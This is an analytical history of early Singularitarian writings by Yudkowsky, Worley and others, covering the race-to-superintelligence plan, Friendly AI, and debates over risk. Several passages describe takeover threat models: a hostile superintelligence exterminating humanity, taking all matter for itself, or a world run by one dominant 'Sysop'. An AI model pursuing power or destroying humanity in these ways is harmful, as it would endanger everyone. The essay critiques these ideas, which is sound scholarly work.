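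Vinge still expected the transition to be extremely fast, but he hoped for a slow one, which he wrote would be "ever so much safer." One of the few developments he considered really deadly was a sudden takeoff during an arms race, in which two states were each convinced that the first to reach superintelligence would win outright and took very big chances in the final hours.

### Vinge's concept or the event itself

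In his replies, Vinge reduced his idea to two modest claims. He said that superhuman intelligence could plausibly be created if technical progress continued "for another few years", and that its existence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". Neither claim specifies a speed or implies that the result will be good. The second is also much weaker than Unpredictability, because people can still act sensibly on something they understand less well.

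These claims disappointed Hanson because he found them hard to object to. He wrote that most thoughtful people would accept that superhuman machines might appear within a billion years and create a world that is hard to imagine. Vinge's radical claim was that this would probably happen within decades and take only a few years, and he had offered little support for it beyond his analogy with evolution. On 16 September, Vinge sent the list a ranking of scenarios. He thought the most likely was a very sudden takeoff through widely distributed computing, followed by no Singularity at all because people fail to manage complex software.

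Hanson gave up the same day. He began with "O.K. Uncle" and said he had been mistaken to assume that Vinge had a concept specific enough to focus a debate. Vinge seemed to mean by "singularity" only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Hanson added that Vinge was unwilling to defend his opinions on timing. This last complaint was a little harsh, since Vinge had warned beforehand that his university work might make him slow or brief, as Hanson (1998) had reported in *Vinge Discussion will be 9/6-19*. But Hanson was right that the symposium had not produced a thesis about speed precise enough to confirm or refute.

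Yudkowsky had objected to the whole exercise five days earlier, after Hanson said he would settle for a consensus that Vinge had not supported his vision with a coherent analysis. Yudkowsky replied that Hanson could ask about Vinge's Singularity, but that this treated it as an idea in Vinge's mind. He was asking about Earth's Singularity, which he regarded as "a real event that happens to a civilization" and that Vinge had noticed rather than invented.

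Yudkowsky was right that an event may happen whether or not the first person to describe it had a good argument. A specific route to superhuman intelligence may work even though Vinge never described it. But anyone who wants to act on the Singularity has to choose which version to plan for. Yudkowsky acknowledged that if it came through improvements to the human brain, his detailed account of a self-improving program would be "totally irrelevant", along with the conclusions he drew from it. Anyone who had relied on that account would then have planned for the wrong event.

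He later parodied the debate in biblical verse. In the parody, the Singularity appears to each man according to his profession. The mathematician Vinge finds it self-referential and unknowable, the economist Hanson expects it to proceed at "a rapid but knowable pace", and Yudkowsky, who loves intelligence, exalts it above all other things.

### A target date

Yudkowsky began his contribution to the symposium by warning that his first allegiance was to the Singularity, not to humanity, and that if it came down to "Us or Them", he was with Them. He wrote that a Singularity happens to every intelligent race that does not destroy itself first, but also that "The Singularity is when we make it." He described the "Singularity 2005" on his T-shirts as a target date, not a prediction. During the discussion, he told the list he thought he could produce a mind with superhuman scientific abilities within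 five years, given computing power equal to a human brain's and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

Vinge wrote that he felt "great emotional resonance" with Yudkowsky's comments and should therefore be very careful in judging them. Yudkowsky had presented the Singularity as both good and very nearly inevitable. Vinge observed that this combination of claims had driven many of the most successful ideologies, whether or not the claims were true. He added that sometimes both are true, and that people should compare their scenarios with events as they unfold and take part as constructively as they can.

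Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013), in *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept*, reprinted eight of the thirteen comments. Yudkowsky's was not among them.

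## The Singularitarian Principles: from believing to advocating

At the end of 1998, Yudkowsky had an argument for hastening the Singularity and a target date printed on his T-shirt, but no name for the people who would help. "Extropian" covered much more than the Singularity, and "Singularitarian", Mark Plus's 1991 term, meant anyone who believed in the idea, whether or not they acted on it. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) gave the word a stricter meaning and set out reasons for living up to it. The document is dated 1 January 2000, but version 1.0.2 includes revisions up to 19 April 2001, and he had changed some of his views by then.

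### From an idea to an event

Two later texts report Plus's definition in slightly different forms. The transhumanist glossary *Lexicon of Terms* gives "one who believes the concept of a Singularity". In the Principles, Yudkowsky quotes an earlier definition that he says was not his, of someone who "advocates the idea that technological progress will cause a singularity in human history". This version already uses the word "advocates", but it refers to advocating a proposition, which a person could do entirely through argument. More's own list of Extropian terms does not settle which version is correct, because in December 2001 he named "singularitarian" among the obvious words he had not yet tried to add.

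Yudkowsky redefined both parts of the word, taking "-arian" to mean an active advocate instead of a believer, and "Singularity" to mean the event itself instead of the idea of it. By his definition, a Singularitarian is someone who thinks it desirable to create greater-than-human intelligence through technology "and who works to that end". This excludes a person who is certain of the Singularity but dreads it, whom the old meaning covered, and includes someone who gives it one chance in ten but works to bring it about. He later recalled, in a remark quoted on the Alignment Forum, that he had asked Plus for "ownership of the word" and Plus had agreed. Ray Kurzweil and others afterwards used it more loosely.

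The new meaning was in use before the document. In April 1999, *LIST* (Yudkowsky, 1999) announced an email list for people who wanted to bring about the Singularity "as fast as possible". Subscribers to the Extropians' list had complained that it had too little about what to do now, that nobody talking there had the resources to act, and that too many posts were poor. The new list was for specific projects and immediate choices. Yudkowsky approved each member himself, looking for time, brains, influence or money. Because brains were easier to find than money, he expected to admit "any random millionaire" with a slight interest.

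The list's charter excluded philosophy, ethics and whether a future is desirable in principle. Members were to take those topics back to the Extropians, though they could briefly cite an ethical principle against a specific proposal. A working group can reasonably set aside whether its goal is good, but people still disagreed about whether the Singularity would be. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had argued about it four months earlier. A group that selects its members partly for dedication is also unlikely to notice if its goal stops being a good one.

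### Who counts as a Singularitarian

Four of the principles define "Singularitarian", and five describe what Singularitarians are usually like. In an earlier draft, Yudkowsky tried to make every principle an exact test that would work even for an artificial mind, but he needed so many qualifications that most of the principles stopped being interesting. People could reject most of the five descriptive principles and still be Singularitarians. More had similarly offered the Extropian Principles as attitudes that Extropians held in common "to various degrees".

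The principle called "Singularity" excludes very little. A Singularitarian may expect an incomprehensible transformation, a world where everyone lives in a private computer-generated paradise, or just enormous economic growth that ends poverty. Yudkowsky thought the choice should make little difference to how people distribute their efforts. That is hard to believe, because someone who expects the Singularity to come from economic growth has good reason to invest in factories and schools. Yudkowsky himself had admitted in 1998 that his account of a self-improving program would be irrelevant if the Singularity came through the human brain. Most of the principle is about psychology. He thought that people who try to imagine a far greater mind begin to reshape themselves in its image, and learn to treat parts of their own personality as human quirks that they can remove or work around.

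Yudkowsky treated activism as a matter of degree, scoring helping when a chance comes along at 25%, looking for chances at 50%, and planning and creating them at 80%. He was lenient about results because many Singularitarians were still waiting for something to do. He did require the will to act, and he hoped the new Singularity Institute would soon give people more to work on.

The principle of Ultratechnology requires the Singularity to be a natural event that technology triggers. Pressing a button is technology, chanting a spell is magic, and doing "something really cool" by pressing a button is ultratechnology. A new personal philosophy that made people wiser would not count, because the improvement has to be in hardware. Religious people may join, and may even believe that the Singularity will set off Armageddon, as long as they use separate words for the two and keep the belief out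 of the engineering. Anyone whose real aim is Armageddon should call themselves an "Armageddonist". Yudkowsky was strict about this because he expected publicity to attract "a lot of loonies".

Yudkowsky used "natural" to mean that the Singularity happens because people cause it. He contrasted this with something that happens because it morally must, and with destiny, which arrives whatever anyone does. If the Singularity were destined, nobody would have a reason to work for it. Yudkowsky had come close to treating it as destiny in December 1998, when he compared it to a truck that nobody could stop or divert. In the Principles he still thought that any species that lasts long enough will create minds greater than its own. But that makes the Singularity inevitable only if the species lasts, and people can affect both whether they last that long and how many years it takes.

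Globalism excludes anyone who wants a Singularity only for themselves. Yudkowsky's example is a woman who believes that the first uploaded person will win everything and shut out the rest of humanity, and who intends to be first. Although she is trying to cause a Singularity, he calls her a posthumanist, not a Singularitarian. Similarly, he says, a man who wants liberty only for himself is not a libertarian. Motives are irrelevant in both cases. A selfish person may support everyone's liberty because it protects their own, and a Singularitarian can be "in it for the godhood" if they believe that godhood is available to everyone else too.

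This test requires people to share a fate, good or bad. Someone who expects the Singularity to exterminate humanity passes if they expect to die too, but someone who plans to save a tenth of humanity, including themselves, and abandon the rest fails. Yudkowsky also had a practical reason for the rule. He thought that if people with private aims took over the word, others would call Singularitarians Nazis and would be correct.

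Yudkowsky doubted that a private Singularity was possible anyway, because the forces involved would be so much larger than any difference between people that they would affect everyone alike. He compared them to a tidal wave crossing a pond and to a billionaire buying shoes. The tidal wave is a fair comparison for a blind force, but a billionaire who hardly notices the price of shoes may still care a great deal which pair he gets. A superintelligence would also have aims, and if its builders gave it the aim of serving them, its power would widen the gap between them and everyone else. Yudkowsky partly allowed for this by adding that a Singularity with Friendly AI, an artificial mind designed to be benevolent, might respect the choices of all sentient minds.

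In March 1999, when Yudkowsky wrote on the Extropians' list that without transhuman intelligence "we're dead meat", a subscriber called den Otter replied, "Not necessarily. Not all of us anyway." He concluded that they needed a spacecraft. Den Otter had his own set of principles for people he called Transtopians, in which he told interested people to gather wealth, sponsor research into uploading and become immortal superintelligences. He justified this by enlightened self-interest, which Globalism permits, but Globalism rules out his readiness to leave other people behind.

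### Apotheosis

Yudkowsky's main moral reason for the Singularity is the Apotheosis, by which he means endless growth in mind and character for every human being, without death or limits on what a person can experience or become. He had posted much of this description to the Extropians' list in September 1999, in *Dreams of Transcendence* (Yudkowsky, 1999). There he presented the Apotheosis as his hope for what "the ultimate good turns out to be", though he still put serving the ultimate good first.

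In the Principles he wrote, "Every day, 150,000 humans die", and added that most of the survivors live in quiet desperation. He listed evils from child abuse and illiteracy to torture and tyranny, and said he could face them because he was working to stop "All of it. Permanently." He cautioned that this could never be a promise. He also said he benefited personally, because he no longer felt the background guilt of living comfortably in a rich country.

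The number comes to about 55 million deaths a year. If the Singularity would end death, bringing it about a day sooner would save another 150,000 lives. This is a much better argument than the one from 1998, because it requires no theory about what has value, only the ordinary belief that it is bad when people die. But that belief is also a reason not to risk everyone's life. About six billion people were alive in 2000, so raising the risk that the Singularity kills them all by one percentage point would mean 60 million more deaths on average. A shortcut that saved a year but added that much risk would lose more lives than it saved, even without counting future generations.

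Yudkowsky also wrote that if there was no ultimate good, Apotheosis was the meaning he would choose. This remark undermines the 1998 argument, which depended on ignoring the possibility of a world without objective values. In such a world, a superintelligence has no right values to discover, so whether people get their Apotheosis depends on the goals its builders gave it.

The formula for the 1998 argument needs another term. As before, let p be the chance that anything has objective value, and q the chance that, if so, the superintelligence serves it. Let r be the chance that it gives people Apotheosis in a world without objective values. If every success is worth 1 and every failure costs 1, the expected value of creating it is

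p(2q − 1) + (1 − p)(2r − 1).

With p at 0.5 and q at 0.9, the old argument gave 0.40 whatever the builders did about the other world. The result is now 0.10 if r is 0.2, and −0.05 if r is 0.05. These invented numbers illustrate why someone who had accepted the old argument might start to worry about design.

Friendly AI is an attempt to raise r, and the Principles mention it under Globalism, Apotheosis and Intelligence. Those passages probably come from later revisions, since Yudkowsky began using the term around 2001. Under Apotheosis, he recalls that he was once sure that superintelligent meant super-ethical, and that super-ethical meant kindness and love. He now labels the first belief "probably true" and the second "unknown". In October 2000, Elaine Walker, another subscriber, told the Extropians that she preferred an older version of their principles because it was easy to remember and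 to chant. Yudkowsky asked what she thought of his own principles, then looked through them and noticed that they needed revision.

He revised other passages, but in the Solidarity principle he still says of an intelligence that "we can rely on it not being blindly destructive", without mentioning design.

### A Singularity fatal to humanity

In his discussion of Solidarity, Yudkowsky wrote that even if people somehow knew that any superintelligence would exterminate them, this "Shiva-Singularity" might still be a goal that all of humanity could share. He found dying in the creation of something better "significantly less pointless" than dying of old age or in a war. He did not find the prospect attractive, but thought people should consider it, partly because doing so would make it less frightening and make them more confident futurists.

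He prepared for this claim by arguing that humanity cannot go on for ever with minds like ours. In the next thousand years, if people survive that long, somebody will build an artificial mind or alter a brain, whatever the safeguards. Given a million years, evolution would do it. In a few hundred billion years the universe will become unliveable unless some intelligence intervenes. Delay would therefore leave people with the same basic options, and meanwhile those now living would die of old age. All four of his grandparents were alive, and he wanted to keep them. He added that the coercion needed for a long delay would push the work into secret laboratories, probably those of rogue states or terrorists. (He also thought that a superintelligence should come before certain weapons, an argument that belongs to his plan for a race against nanotechnology.)

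The comparison between the two kinds of death leaves out what happens to everyone else. When people die of old age, their children and students outlive them, as do most of the things they cared about. In a Shiva-Singularity, everyone dies at once and no later generations are born. By Yudkowsky's own figures, even a humanity that never improved itself might have hundreds of billions of years before the universe became unliveable. He would answer that somebody is bound to build a superintelligence long before then. But if every superintelligence is fatal, that is a reason to delay building one as long as possible, because more people could live in the meantime.

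It is also unclear what would make the successor "something better". Under Apotheosis, Yudkowsky imagines superintelligences that break people up for their atoms, and suggests that they may be right. In this scenario, people who became intelligent enough to understand the issues would agree and kill themselves. This assumes that the enhancement would only teach them things. If it also changed what they cared about, their agreement would be no better evidence that the superintelligences were right than the agreement of someone who had taken a drug that makes them approve of everything.

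The lack of any sign of alien intelligence also troubled Yudkowsky. If superintelligence is a natural stage in the life of every species, some older species should already have reached it and filled the universe, Earth included. He admitted that he could not think of any outcome, from complete success to complete failure, that fitted what astronomers see, and concluded that "something mysterious happens, and it happens to everyone". The admission was candid, but it meant that he had no account of the life of intelligent species that matched the evidence, even though such an account was one of his main reasons for thinking the Singularity unavoidable.

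### Why a greater mind should judge better

Yudkowsky's "ultimate" reason for advocating the Singularity rested on the arguments people had not yet discovered. A Neanderthal could not have followed a modern debate on ethics. Anyone who uses a new argument in such a debate implies that people who lived before its discovery would have got the answer wrong, as would their own younger self. Yudkowsky thought he would get everything wrong without what he had learned in the previous five years, and he believed that at least as many fundamental arguments were still undiscovered. If so, he reasoned, the best thing to do is create a mind that can find them. He called this the "sovereignty of intelligence".

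The history is persuasive up to a point. People have often corrected their moral views by thinking harder, and they probably had not finished doing so by 2000. But in these examples, the person persuaded by a new argument already cares about its subject. A woman who changes her mind about how to treat her children was trying to treat them well all along. A greater mind with other aims would use the same arguments for other purposes, just as a brilliant lawyer strengthens only the case of the side that hired them. An appeal to a better judge therefore works only if the judge is trying to answer the same question, and intelligence alone does not guarantee that.

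By 2001 Yudkowsky had moved some way towards this view. He wrote that Friendly AI aimed at matching or exceeding human philosophical ability, not just at "specifying some particular brand of altruism". Its designers would have to arrange for such a mind to take up human questions in the first place.

The argument also applies to his own programme. If at least one argument as deep as the sovereignty of intelligence is missing, that argument might count against hurrying, or against creating a superintelligence at all. People who expect to find they were wrong should prefer actions they can reverse. A great many people would die during another ten years of waiting, but a later generation could still decide to go ahead, while nobody could undo a fatal Singularity.

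Den Otter attacked the underlying premise of Externalism, Yudkowsky's assumption that morality has real answers nobody yet knows. On 1 September 1999, Yudkowsky had said on the list that Singularitarianism was better than transhumanism, and best when combined with Externalism. Den Otter called Externalism "a figment of the imagination" and "unfounded speculation at best", and said self-interest was at least real and practical. He was right that Yudkowsky had no evidence for Externalism. But self-interest does not follow from rejecting Externalism, since a person's concern for their grandparents is as real and practical as their concern for themselves.

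Yudkowsky meant the commitment to intelligence as protection against his own zeal. He wrote that he might be a fanatic but would not be a stupid one, and that the judgment "That's stupid" should take priority over any ideology, including Singularitarianism. He conceded that this helps only someone who can tell when an idea is stupid.

### A movement without leaders

Independence means each Singularitarian has the Singularity as a personal goal. If all the others died in "a tragic trucking accident", the last one would carry on alone. In Yudkowsky's example, Alice gives Bob a million dollars for his plan, and Bob hires Carol to write an artificial mind. Bob owes Alice no gratitude and Carol owes Bob no obedience, because each is using the others to reach their own goal. Yudkowsky regarded ranks and leaders as habits left over from hunter-gatherer politics, and thought Singularitarians should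 work together as artificial minds would, because they happen to want the same thing. He admitted that the principle was controversial and that nobody yet knew how well it would work.

People who share a goal still disagree about how to reach it. If Carol thinks Bob's design is dangerous, their common goal does not settle which of them should give way, and whoever controls the money probably decides. Companies and laboratories have rules about authority partly to settle such disagreements.

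Yudkowsky insisted that he had no authority over other Singularitarians, but he controlled the group's mailing list and the definition of "Singularitarian". Under the list's rules, members should have at least 80% support in a poll before saying what "Singularitarians think". Yudkowsky wrote the Principles himself, and one of their stated purposes was to make such statements easier. In September 2000 John Smart asked for a vote on changing the name to "Singularians", and another subscriber, John Grigg, joked that it should be "Eliezerarians". Yudkowsky replied, "This is not a cult". When Damien Broderick suggested "Vernans", after Vinge, Yudkowsky answered, "We don't care about the Singularity meme; we care about the Singularity itself", although he had written in the Principles that he wanted to shape Singularitarians by shaping the meme.

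### Leaving other people's technology alone

Under Nonsuppression, Singularitarians should not try to stop technologies they fear. This is an odd rule for Yudkowsky, who believed that nanotechnology would inevitably lead to a short, planet-wide war. The rule came out of an exchange with the Transtopians, whose principles included monitoring research into conscious AI and curbing it if necessary. On the same day as the argument about Externalism, a subscriber named Edwin Evans asked whether governments might postpone disaster by banning nanotechnology. Evans thought a ban could work because the research needed so much money and organisation. In *Principle of Nonsuppression*, Yudkowsky (1999) replied that he was "still running the numbers" but might add the rule.

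Yudkowsky later defended the principle against suppression by comparing the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two parties does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. If one group hopes for AI and fears nanotechnology, and a second group has the opposite view, each would like to see the other's field banned. If both campaign, both may succeed, leaving the two technologies to criminals and renegade states. Yudkowsky also thought a campaign against one technology would spread to others, because politicians who heard about one would soon hear about the rest. Someone who pushed for a "Nanotechnology Suppression Act" would get a "Comprehensive Ultratechnology Regulation Bill". His solution was that Singularitarians would not start a campaign of suppression but could respond to one in kind. He warned that if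 the Transtopians got AI regulated, he might have to push for rules on nanotechnology.

Mutual restraint is better for both groups only if the technologies they fear are less deadly than they believe. Someone convinced that nanotechnology will destroy the world gains nothing from an agreement to let it proceed, unless a ban would fail anyway. So the principle depends on the practical claim that suppression does not work, which den Otter disputed. He wrote that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons had been "a *great* idea" and that without it people would probably be dead. He also asked whether Yudkowsky was trying to "monopolize the definition of Singularitarianism".

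In reply, Yudkowsky distinguished between creating a technology and spreading it. He opposed suppressing research and development but was "fully in favor" of preventing proliferation, and he kept this distinction in the Principles. The principle therefore forbade lobbying for a law on laboratories, but it was compatible with the much stronger position he took on the list. He wrote there that once Zyvex, a nanotechnology company, had succeeded, he would support its "immediately conquering the world" to keep the technology from anyone else, though he doubted that it would have the means.

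The last defence of Nonsuppression is ethical. Yudkowsky wrote that people with evolved emotions cannot trust themselves to steer the future without safeguards, and that he could not presume to know better than the transhumanists who were developing dangerous technologies. He did not know, for instance, whether AI could be built without hardware from nanotechnology. This modesty is sensible, but he applied it only to suppressing technology. Creating a superintelligence as fast as possible is also an attempt to steer the future, so the same doubts about human judgement apply to it.

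### The FAQ

Newcomers who found the Principles too long could read the short answers in *Singularitarian FAQ*, edited by Gordon Worley. Worley defines a Singularitarian as someone who "advocates and works to produce the Singularity", so Yudkowsky's meaning had taken hold at least among his allies. Worley describes Yudkowsky's Principles as "just his ideas" about what Singularitarians should be like, as the principle of Independence would suggest.

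Worley faced the objection, raised by Bostrom in 1998, that people who cannot know anything about the world after the Singularity have no reason to work for it. Asked what life will be like then, he answers that "no one is really sure", because human attempts to simulate it would be flawed and biased. Yet he says Singularitarians expect general enlightenment, an end to pain and suffering, and as much life as anyone wants, and he does not explain how they avoid the same bias. Yudkowsky has the same problem in the Principles, where he quotes Vinge's passage about a world beyond our understanding and also describes the best of all possible worlds. He is more careful, calling the Apotheosis a possibility and accepting that it may be unattainable. But a possibility is not enough to justify a plan, because an unknown future might also contain things worse than death. Anyone who wants to hurry towards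 it needs some reason to think the good outcomes are likelier, or that people can make them so.

Friendly AI could supply that reason, and Worley relies on it. He is blunter than Yudkowsky about the danger. He writes that if people created a superintelligence right away, the chances of it being unfriendly, stupid or evil would all be very high. For example, an AI told to love its creator might turn the universe into copies of its creator. He considers such stupid errors easy to prevent and worries more about a machine that takes all matter for its own use. His remedies are Friendly AI beforehand and, afterwards, the "Sysop", a superintelligence that would keep order.

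Because research would make the Singularity both nearer and safer, Worley saw no reason to delay. Singularitarians wanted it "as soon as possible and as safely as possible", to save millions of lives. The same work can serve both aims, but they conflict once a team has a machine that can improve itself and only a half-finished design for making it benevolent. The team could not decide from the slogan whether to switch the machine on.

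Worley also calls the Singularity inevitable and gives this as the reason for emphasising safety. That conflicts with Yudkowsky's definition, since nobody can make a certain event more likely. It also conflicts with a statement elsewhere in the FAQ that if the Singularity has not come by 2030, a disaster has probably prevented it. Still, inevitability is a better argument for changing priorities than anything in the Principles, because if superintelligence is coming whatever Singularitarians do, they can help most by improving the kind that arrives.

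Worley likewise asked frightened opponents not to block the work and to help develop safe versions of AI and nanotechnology, so that those who wished could go on living much as before. He promised critics that a Singularitarian without a good answer would admit it and suggest that they do more research or wait until somebody found an answer.

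## The Plan to Singularity: a race against nanotechnology

The Singularitarian Principles explain who should work for the Singularity and why, but say little about what the work is. Yudkowsky published that part separately on 1 January 2000 as *The Plan to Singularity*, a document of about 400 kilobytes that covers topics from programming languages to what to do after a nuclear war. Yudkowsky (2000) called it an "interventionist timeline" because he was describing how to change the future, not predicting it. Its dates are therefore targets that he could miss and still have been right to aim for, whereas Vinge's forecast is wrong if nothing has happened by the end of 2030.

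Yudkowsky believed that nobody had sketched a complete path to the Singularity before, and wrote that his plan "has no competition". A quarter of a century later, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* similarly complained that nobody has a plan for what to do if AI "turns out to be real".

### What counted as success

Yudkowsky redefined the Singularity that Singularitarians were aiming for as a world with "at least one transhuman with enough power to prevent catastrophe" and to carry things forward. He counted any event that destroyed all intelligent life in the Solar System as failure, because it would rule out a Singularity forever. He added that most Singularitarians wanted to share the Singularity with as much of humanity as possible, so a war that killed billions would probably be at least a partial failure.

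The new goal is a position of power from which somebody can stop the next disaster, whatever else that somebody wants. An AI that killed everyone and went on to explore the galaxy would be a very powerful transhuman, and the Solar System would still contain intelligent life. Under these definitions, that is at worst a partial failure. Yudkowsky was consistent, since he had accepted in the Principles that even a Singularity fatal to humanity might be worth sharing. But a reader who had joined for the Apotheosis, his hope of endless growth for every human being, would not find it in the definition of success.

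### Why AI had to come first

The strategic argument starts in the Principle of Solidarity, where Yudkowsky wrote, "Sooner or later, someone will create either a superweapon or a superintelligence." He argued that people could choose only which came first, and he wanted it to be the superintelligence because, unlike a weapon, it could have a conscience.

The superweapon Yudkowsky feared most was molecular nanotechnology. Den Otter, the subscriber who hoped to escape into space, thought people would have time to do so. Yudkowsky (1999) replied in *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading (was IA vs AI)* with a timetable that starts from the first assembler, a machine that builds things atom by atom. He expected "military attack goo", a weapon made of tiny self-copying machines, after three months and spaceships after six. Shields against accidental grey goo would take a year, a working lunar colony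 two years and uploading four. He thought there would never be a shield against military goo.

He also considered who would control the assembler. If the nanotechnology company Zyvex built it, he thought the American government would confiscate it, unless Zyvex could hide it until the company was strong enough to fight the government and win. A government that had the assembler might use it to conquer the world or keep it secret, and if the secret got out, another state might launch a pre-emptive nuclear strike. These scenarios all seemed to him to end in dictatorship or war. In the Plan, he argued that nanoweapons lack the built-in limitations of nuclear weapons that had helped to prevent a nuclear war.

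Yudkowsky admitted he found it "difficult to visualize the specific descent into chaos". He could find no account of what nanotechnology could do at each stage, or how long the software would take. This gap is serious because the plan's urgency depends on the timetable. If useful machines are very hard to design, progress will come in small steps, and no laboratory will suddenly be three months ahead of the world's defences.

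Vinge had argued that banning a technology only lets somebody else develop it first, and Yudkowsky made the same claim part of his strategy. He compared banning nanotechnology to refusing to develop nuclear weapons in the Second World War, which could have given Hitler victory. He told den Otter that he could stop only the people he could influence, who were "probably the best of all evils". If nobody could prevent nanotechnological weapons, the remaining option was to build a superintelligence first.

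### How he chose the dates

An appendix to the Plan explains "navigation", Yudkowsky's name for the skill of choosing between futures. For each action, the navigator multiplies the value of each possible future by its probability and adds up the results. In his example, one action gives a 30% chance of a nanotechnological war and a 50% chance of the Singularity, while another gives a 20% chance of the war and a 45% chance of the Singularity. He did not assign values to these outcomes. If the Singularity has a value of 1 and the war has a value of −L, the two actions are worth 0.5 − 0.3L and 0.45 − 0.2L, so the second is better whenever L is more than one half. A navigator might therefore accept a lower chance of the Singularity to make war less likely.

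Yudkowsky said he had never done this arithmetic, because rough magnitudes were enough for clear advice. If small changes in the assumptions would alter the advice, he thought people should decide some other way.

To find deadlines, he estimated when each technology would arrive at the current rate of progress if none of the others came first.

| Technology | Yudkowsky's estimate |
|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology | 2010 or earlier |
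| Adults re-engineered to be more rational | 2015 |
| Artificial intelligence | 2020 |
| Headbands that link a mind to a computer | 2020 |
| Adults whose brains were enhanced in childhood | 2030 |
| Uploading | 2040 |
| Uploading for everybody | 2060 |

In July 1999 Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology in 2015, but he soon moved the date earlier. In the Plan he first gave even odds that it would arrive by 2012 and a 95% chance that it would arrive between 2002 and 2020, then moved the midpoint to 2010 or earlier because of reported breakthroughs and new investment. When he announced the Plan in *SITE* (Yudkowsky, 2000), he set a target of 2010, assuming work started soon. But a project that finished in 2010 would have about an even chance of losing the race to nanotechnology, so he preferred 2005. He did not count on finishing by then, or on having until 2020.

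AI had to arrive at least ten years ahead of schedule, and uploading thirty. Yudkowsky also thought money and effort could speed up AI much more easily. But he estimated that some enhanced adults would arrive five years before AI, so his case against intelligence enhancement could not rest on the dates alone. In his 1999 message to den Otter, he pointed out that programmers could at least try to run an AI on a network of home computers, while surgically enhancing a brain would take a hospital, imaging equipment and a specialised laboratory.

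Yudkowsky also thought an enhanced human would be less trustworthy than an AI. He argued that human minds are messy and did not evolve to survive changes to their basic design, so the risk of "destructive insanity" was far higher. Even from a selfish standpoint, he would trust an AI more than an upload or himself. But he was comparing the known faults of humans with the still unknown faults of a "clean, elegant AI" that nobody had designed.

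### The programme

Yudkowsky planned the sequence of technologies by working backwards from a seed AI, a program that would start below human ability and repeatedly redesign itself. On 28 April 1999, he realised that a new programming language, which he called Flare, could lead to a compiler that improves its own code, and from there to the Singularity. Flare existed only as half a megabyte of notes, and he apologised for the "aggravated vaporware", meaning software announced before it exists.

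The plan centered on Aicore, an open-source AI architecture. Yudkowsky thought a mind was too complex for any single project with realistic funding to build, but that good ideas would attract volunteers if the code was free. Programmers would add modules for particular subjects, such as chess or cash flow, and Aicore would supply the general reasoning. He modeled it on Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, which had produced promising results in fields from games to circuit design. Yudkowsky considered Eurisko the only real attempt anyone had made at an artificial mind.

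He planned for an industry as well, because he did not want to rely on volunteers alone. Its first product would be a tool for programmers. People have a visual cortex but no "codic cortex", he wrote, so a human programmer is like a blind painter. Information technology accounted for half of American capital spending, and companies would pay for anything that made software much cheaper to develop. An AI that could improve other programs would also be a step towards one that could improve itself. The industry would sustain demand for faster chips, which would help produce the supercomputers on which Singularitarians would eventually run the seed AI.

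A nonprofit Singularity Institute would coordinate the project, beginning with one or two full-time developers. He estimated that it would need about $100,000 to start and $300,000 to be sure of surviving three years. He hoped that Silicon Valley millionaires would eventually provide most of the money. He was "extremely reluctant" to be the founder because he thought he lacked the personality for it, and he asked readers to suggest someone with more charisma.

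Yudkowsky also planned what to tell different audiences. He ranked people by their "future shock level", the most advanced technology they were comfortable with, and advised writers to avoid jumps of more than two levels. Internet tycoons and programmers would be told the whole idea. Introductory articles for less prepared readers would discuss AI and nanotechnology but leave out godlike superintelligences. He thought it would be safest if only technology enthusiasts heard of the Singularity or believed in it, but he doubted this would last. He also expected public and political opposition, and intended the project to resist regulation of AI.

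Yudkowsky thought writers could let readers feel the attraction of the Singularity before explaining the risks, but that it would be wrong to use that attraction to persuade them that there were no risks. This is a reasonable rule for an honest advocate, but it depends on the advocate having judged the risks correctly. Yudkowsky expected most of the apparent drawbacks to turn out not to matter.

### If nanotechnology won

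Yudkowsky had plans for losing the race. The first priority would be to keep the species alive, even at the expense of individuals, "including ourselves". He wanted engineers to design survival stations in space before anyone invented nanotechnology, so that people could launch them as soon as possible afterwards. By his 1999 timetable, attack goo would arrive three months before spaceships, so any time saved could be decisive. In case of nuclear war, he suggested storing knowledge of AI and computing somewhere likely to survive, perhaps Australia, for the next civilisation.

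Yudkowsky thought the most effective preparation was to design a "brute-force" seed AI and leave it switched off until nanotechnology supplied enormously powerful computers. He compared it to the chess computer Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov by examining vastly more moves. A program with little insight might similarly reach human intelligence by searching.

This is the most dangerous idea in the Plan. Builders would barely understand a mind that reached human ability through blind search, and they would be starting it during the worst emergency in history. The idea also weakens the argument that AI is in a race with nanotechnology, because if nanotechnology would quickly make AI possible, losing by a few months would matter only if the war began almost immediately.

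### Whether racing improved the odds

Den Otter's main objection was that superintelligence, which Yudkowsky was racing to build, was deadlier than nanotechnology. People might run from nanotechnology or fight it, he argued, but a hostile superintelligence would keep inventing new ways to defeat them. He compared Yudkowsky's plan to using a nuclear weapon against a riot. Yudkowsky replied that it made little difference whether the planet was vaporised or toasted to charcoal.

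In July 1999 Yudkowsky put the chance that superintelligences would be benevolent at 50%, and used 10% as an extremely pessimistic figure. Den Otter asked whether Yudkowsky would step into a machine that had a 90% chance of killing him. Yudkowsky answered that den Otter's own plan, to be among the first people to upload, had at most a 1% chance of working. He added that the probability of a friendly superintelligence was "absolute", meaning that nobody could raise it.

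A calculation shows how much depends on that last claim. It is a reconstruction, and its numbers are invented apart from his 50%. It assumes that a benevolent superintelligence would prevent a nanotechnological war, and that if nanotechnology comes first, people must survive it and then face AI as well. The table gives the overall chance of a good outcome.

| Chance of surviving nanotechnology | AI first, in a hurry | AI later, no safer (50%) | AI later, made safer (70%) |
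|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 15% | 21% |
| 70% | 50% | 35% | 49% |
| 90% | 50% | 45% | 63% |

If nobody can make AI safer, hurrying is better in every row, even if AI is more likely than nanotechnology to cause a catastrophe. People will have to face AI sooner or later, and a good result would remove the danger from nanotechnology. Den Otter's objection therefore doesn't refute the Plan by itself. But if extra time can raise the chance of a benevolent AI from 50% to 70%, hurrying is better only when the chance of surviving nanotechnology is below about 71%. The advice then depends on two numbers that nobody knew, and Yudkowsky had told navigators to decide some other way in that situation.

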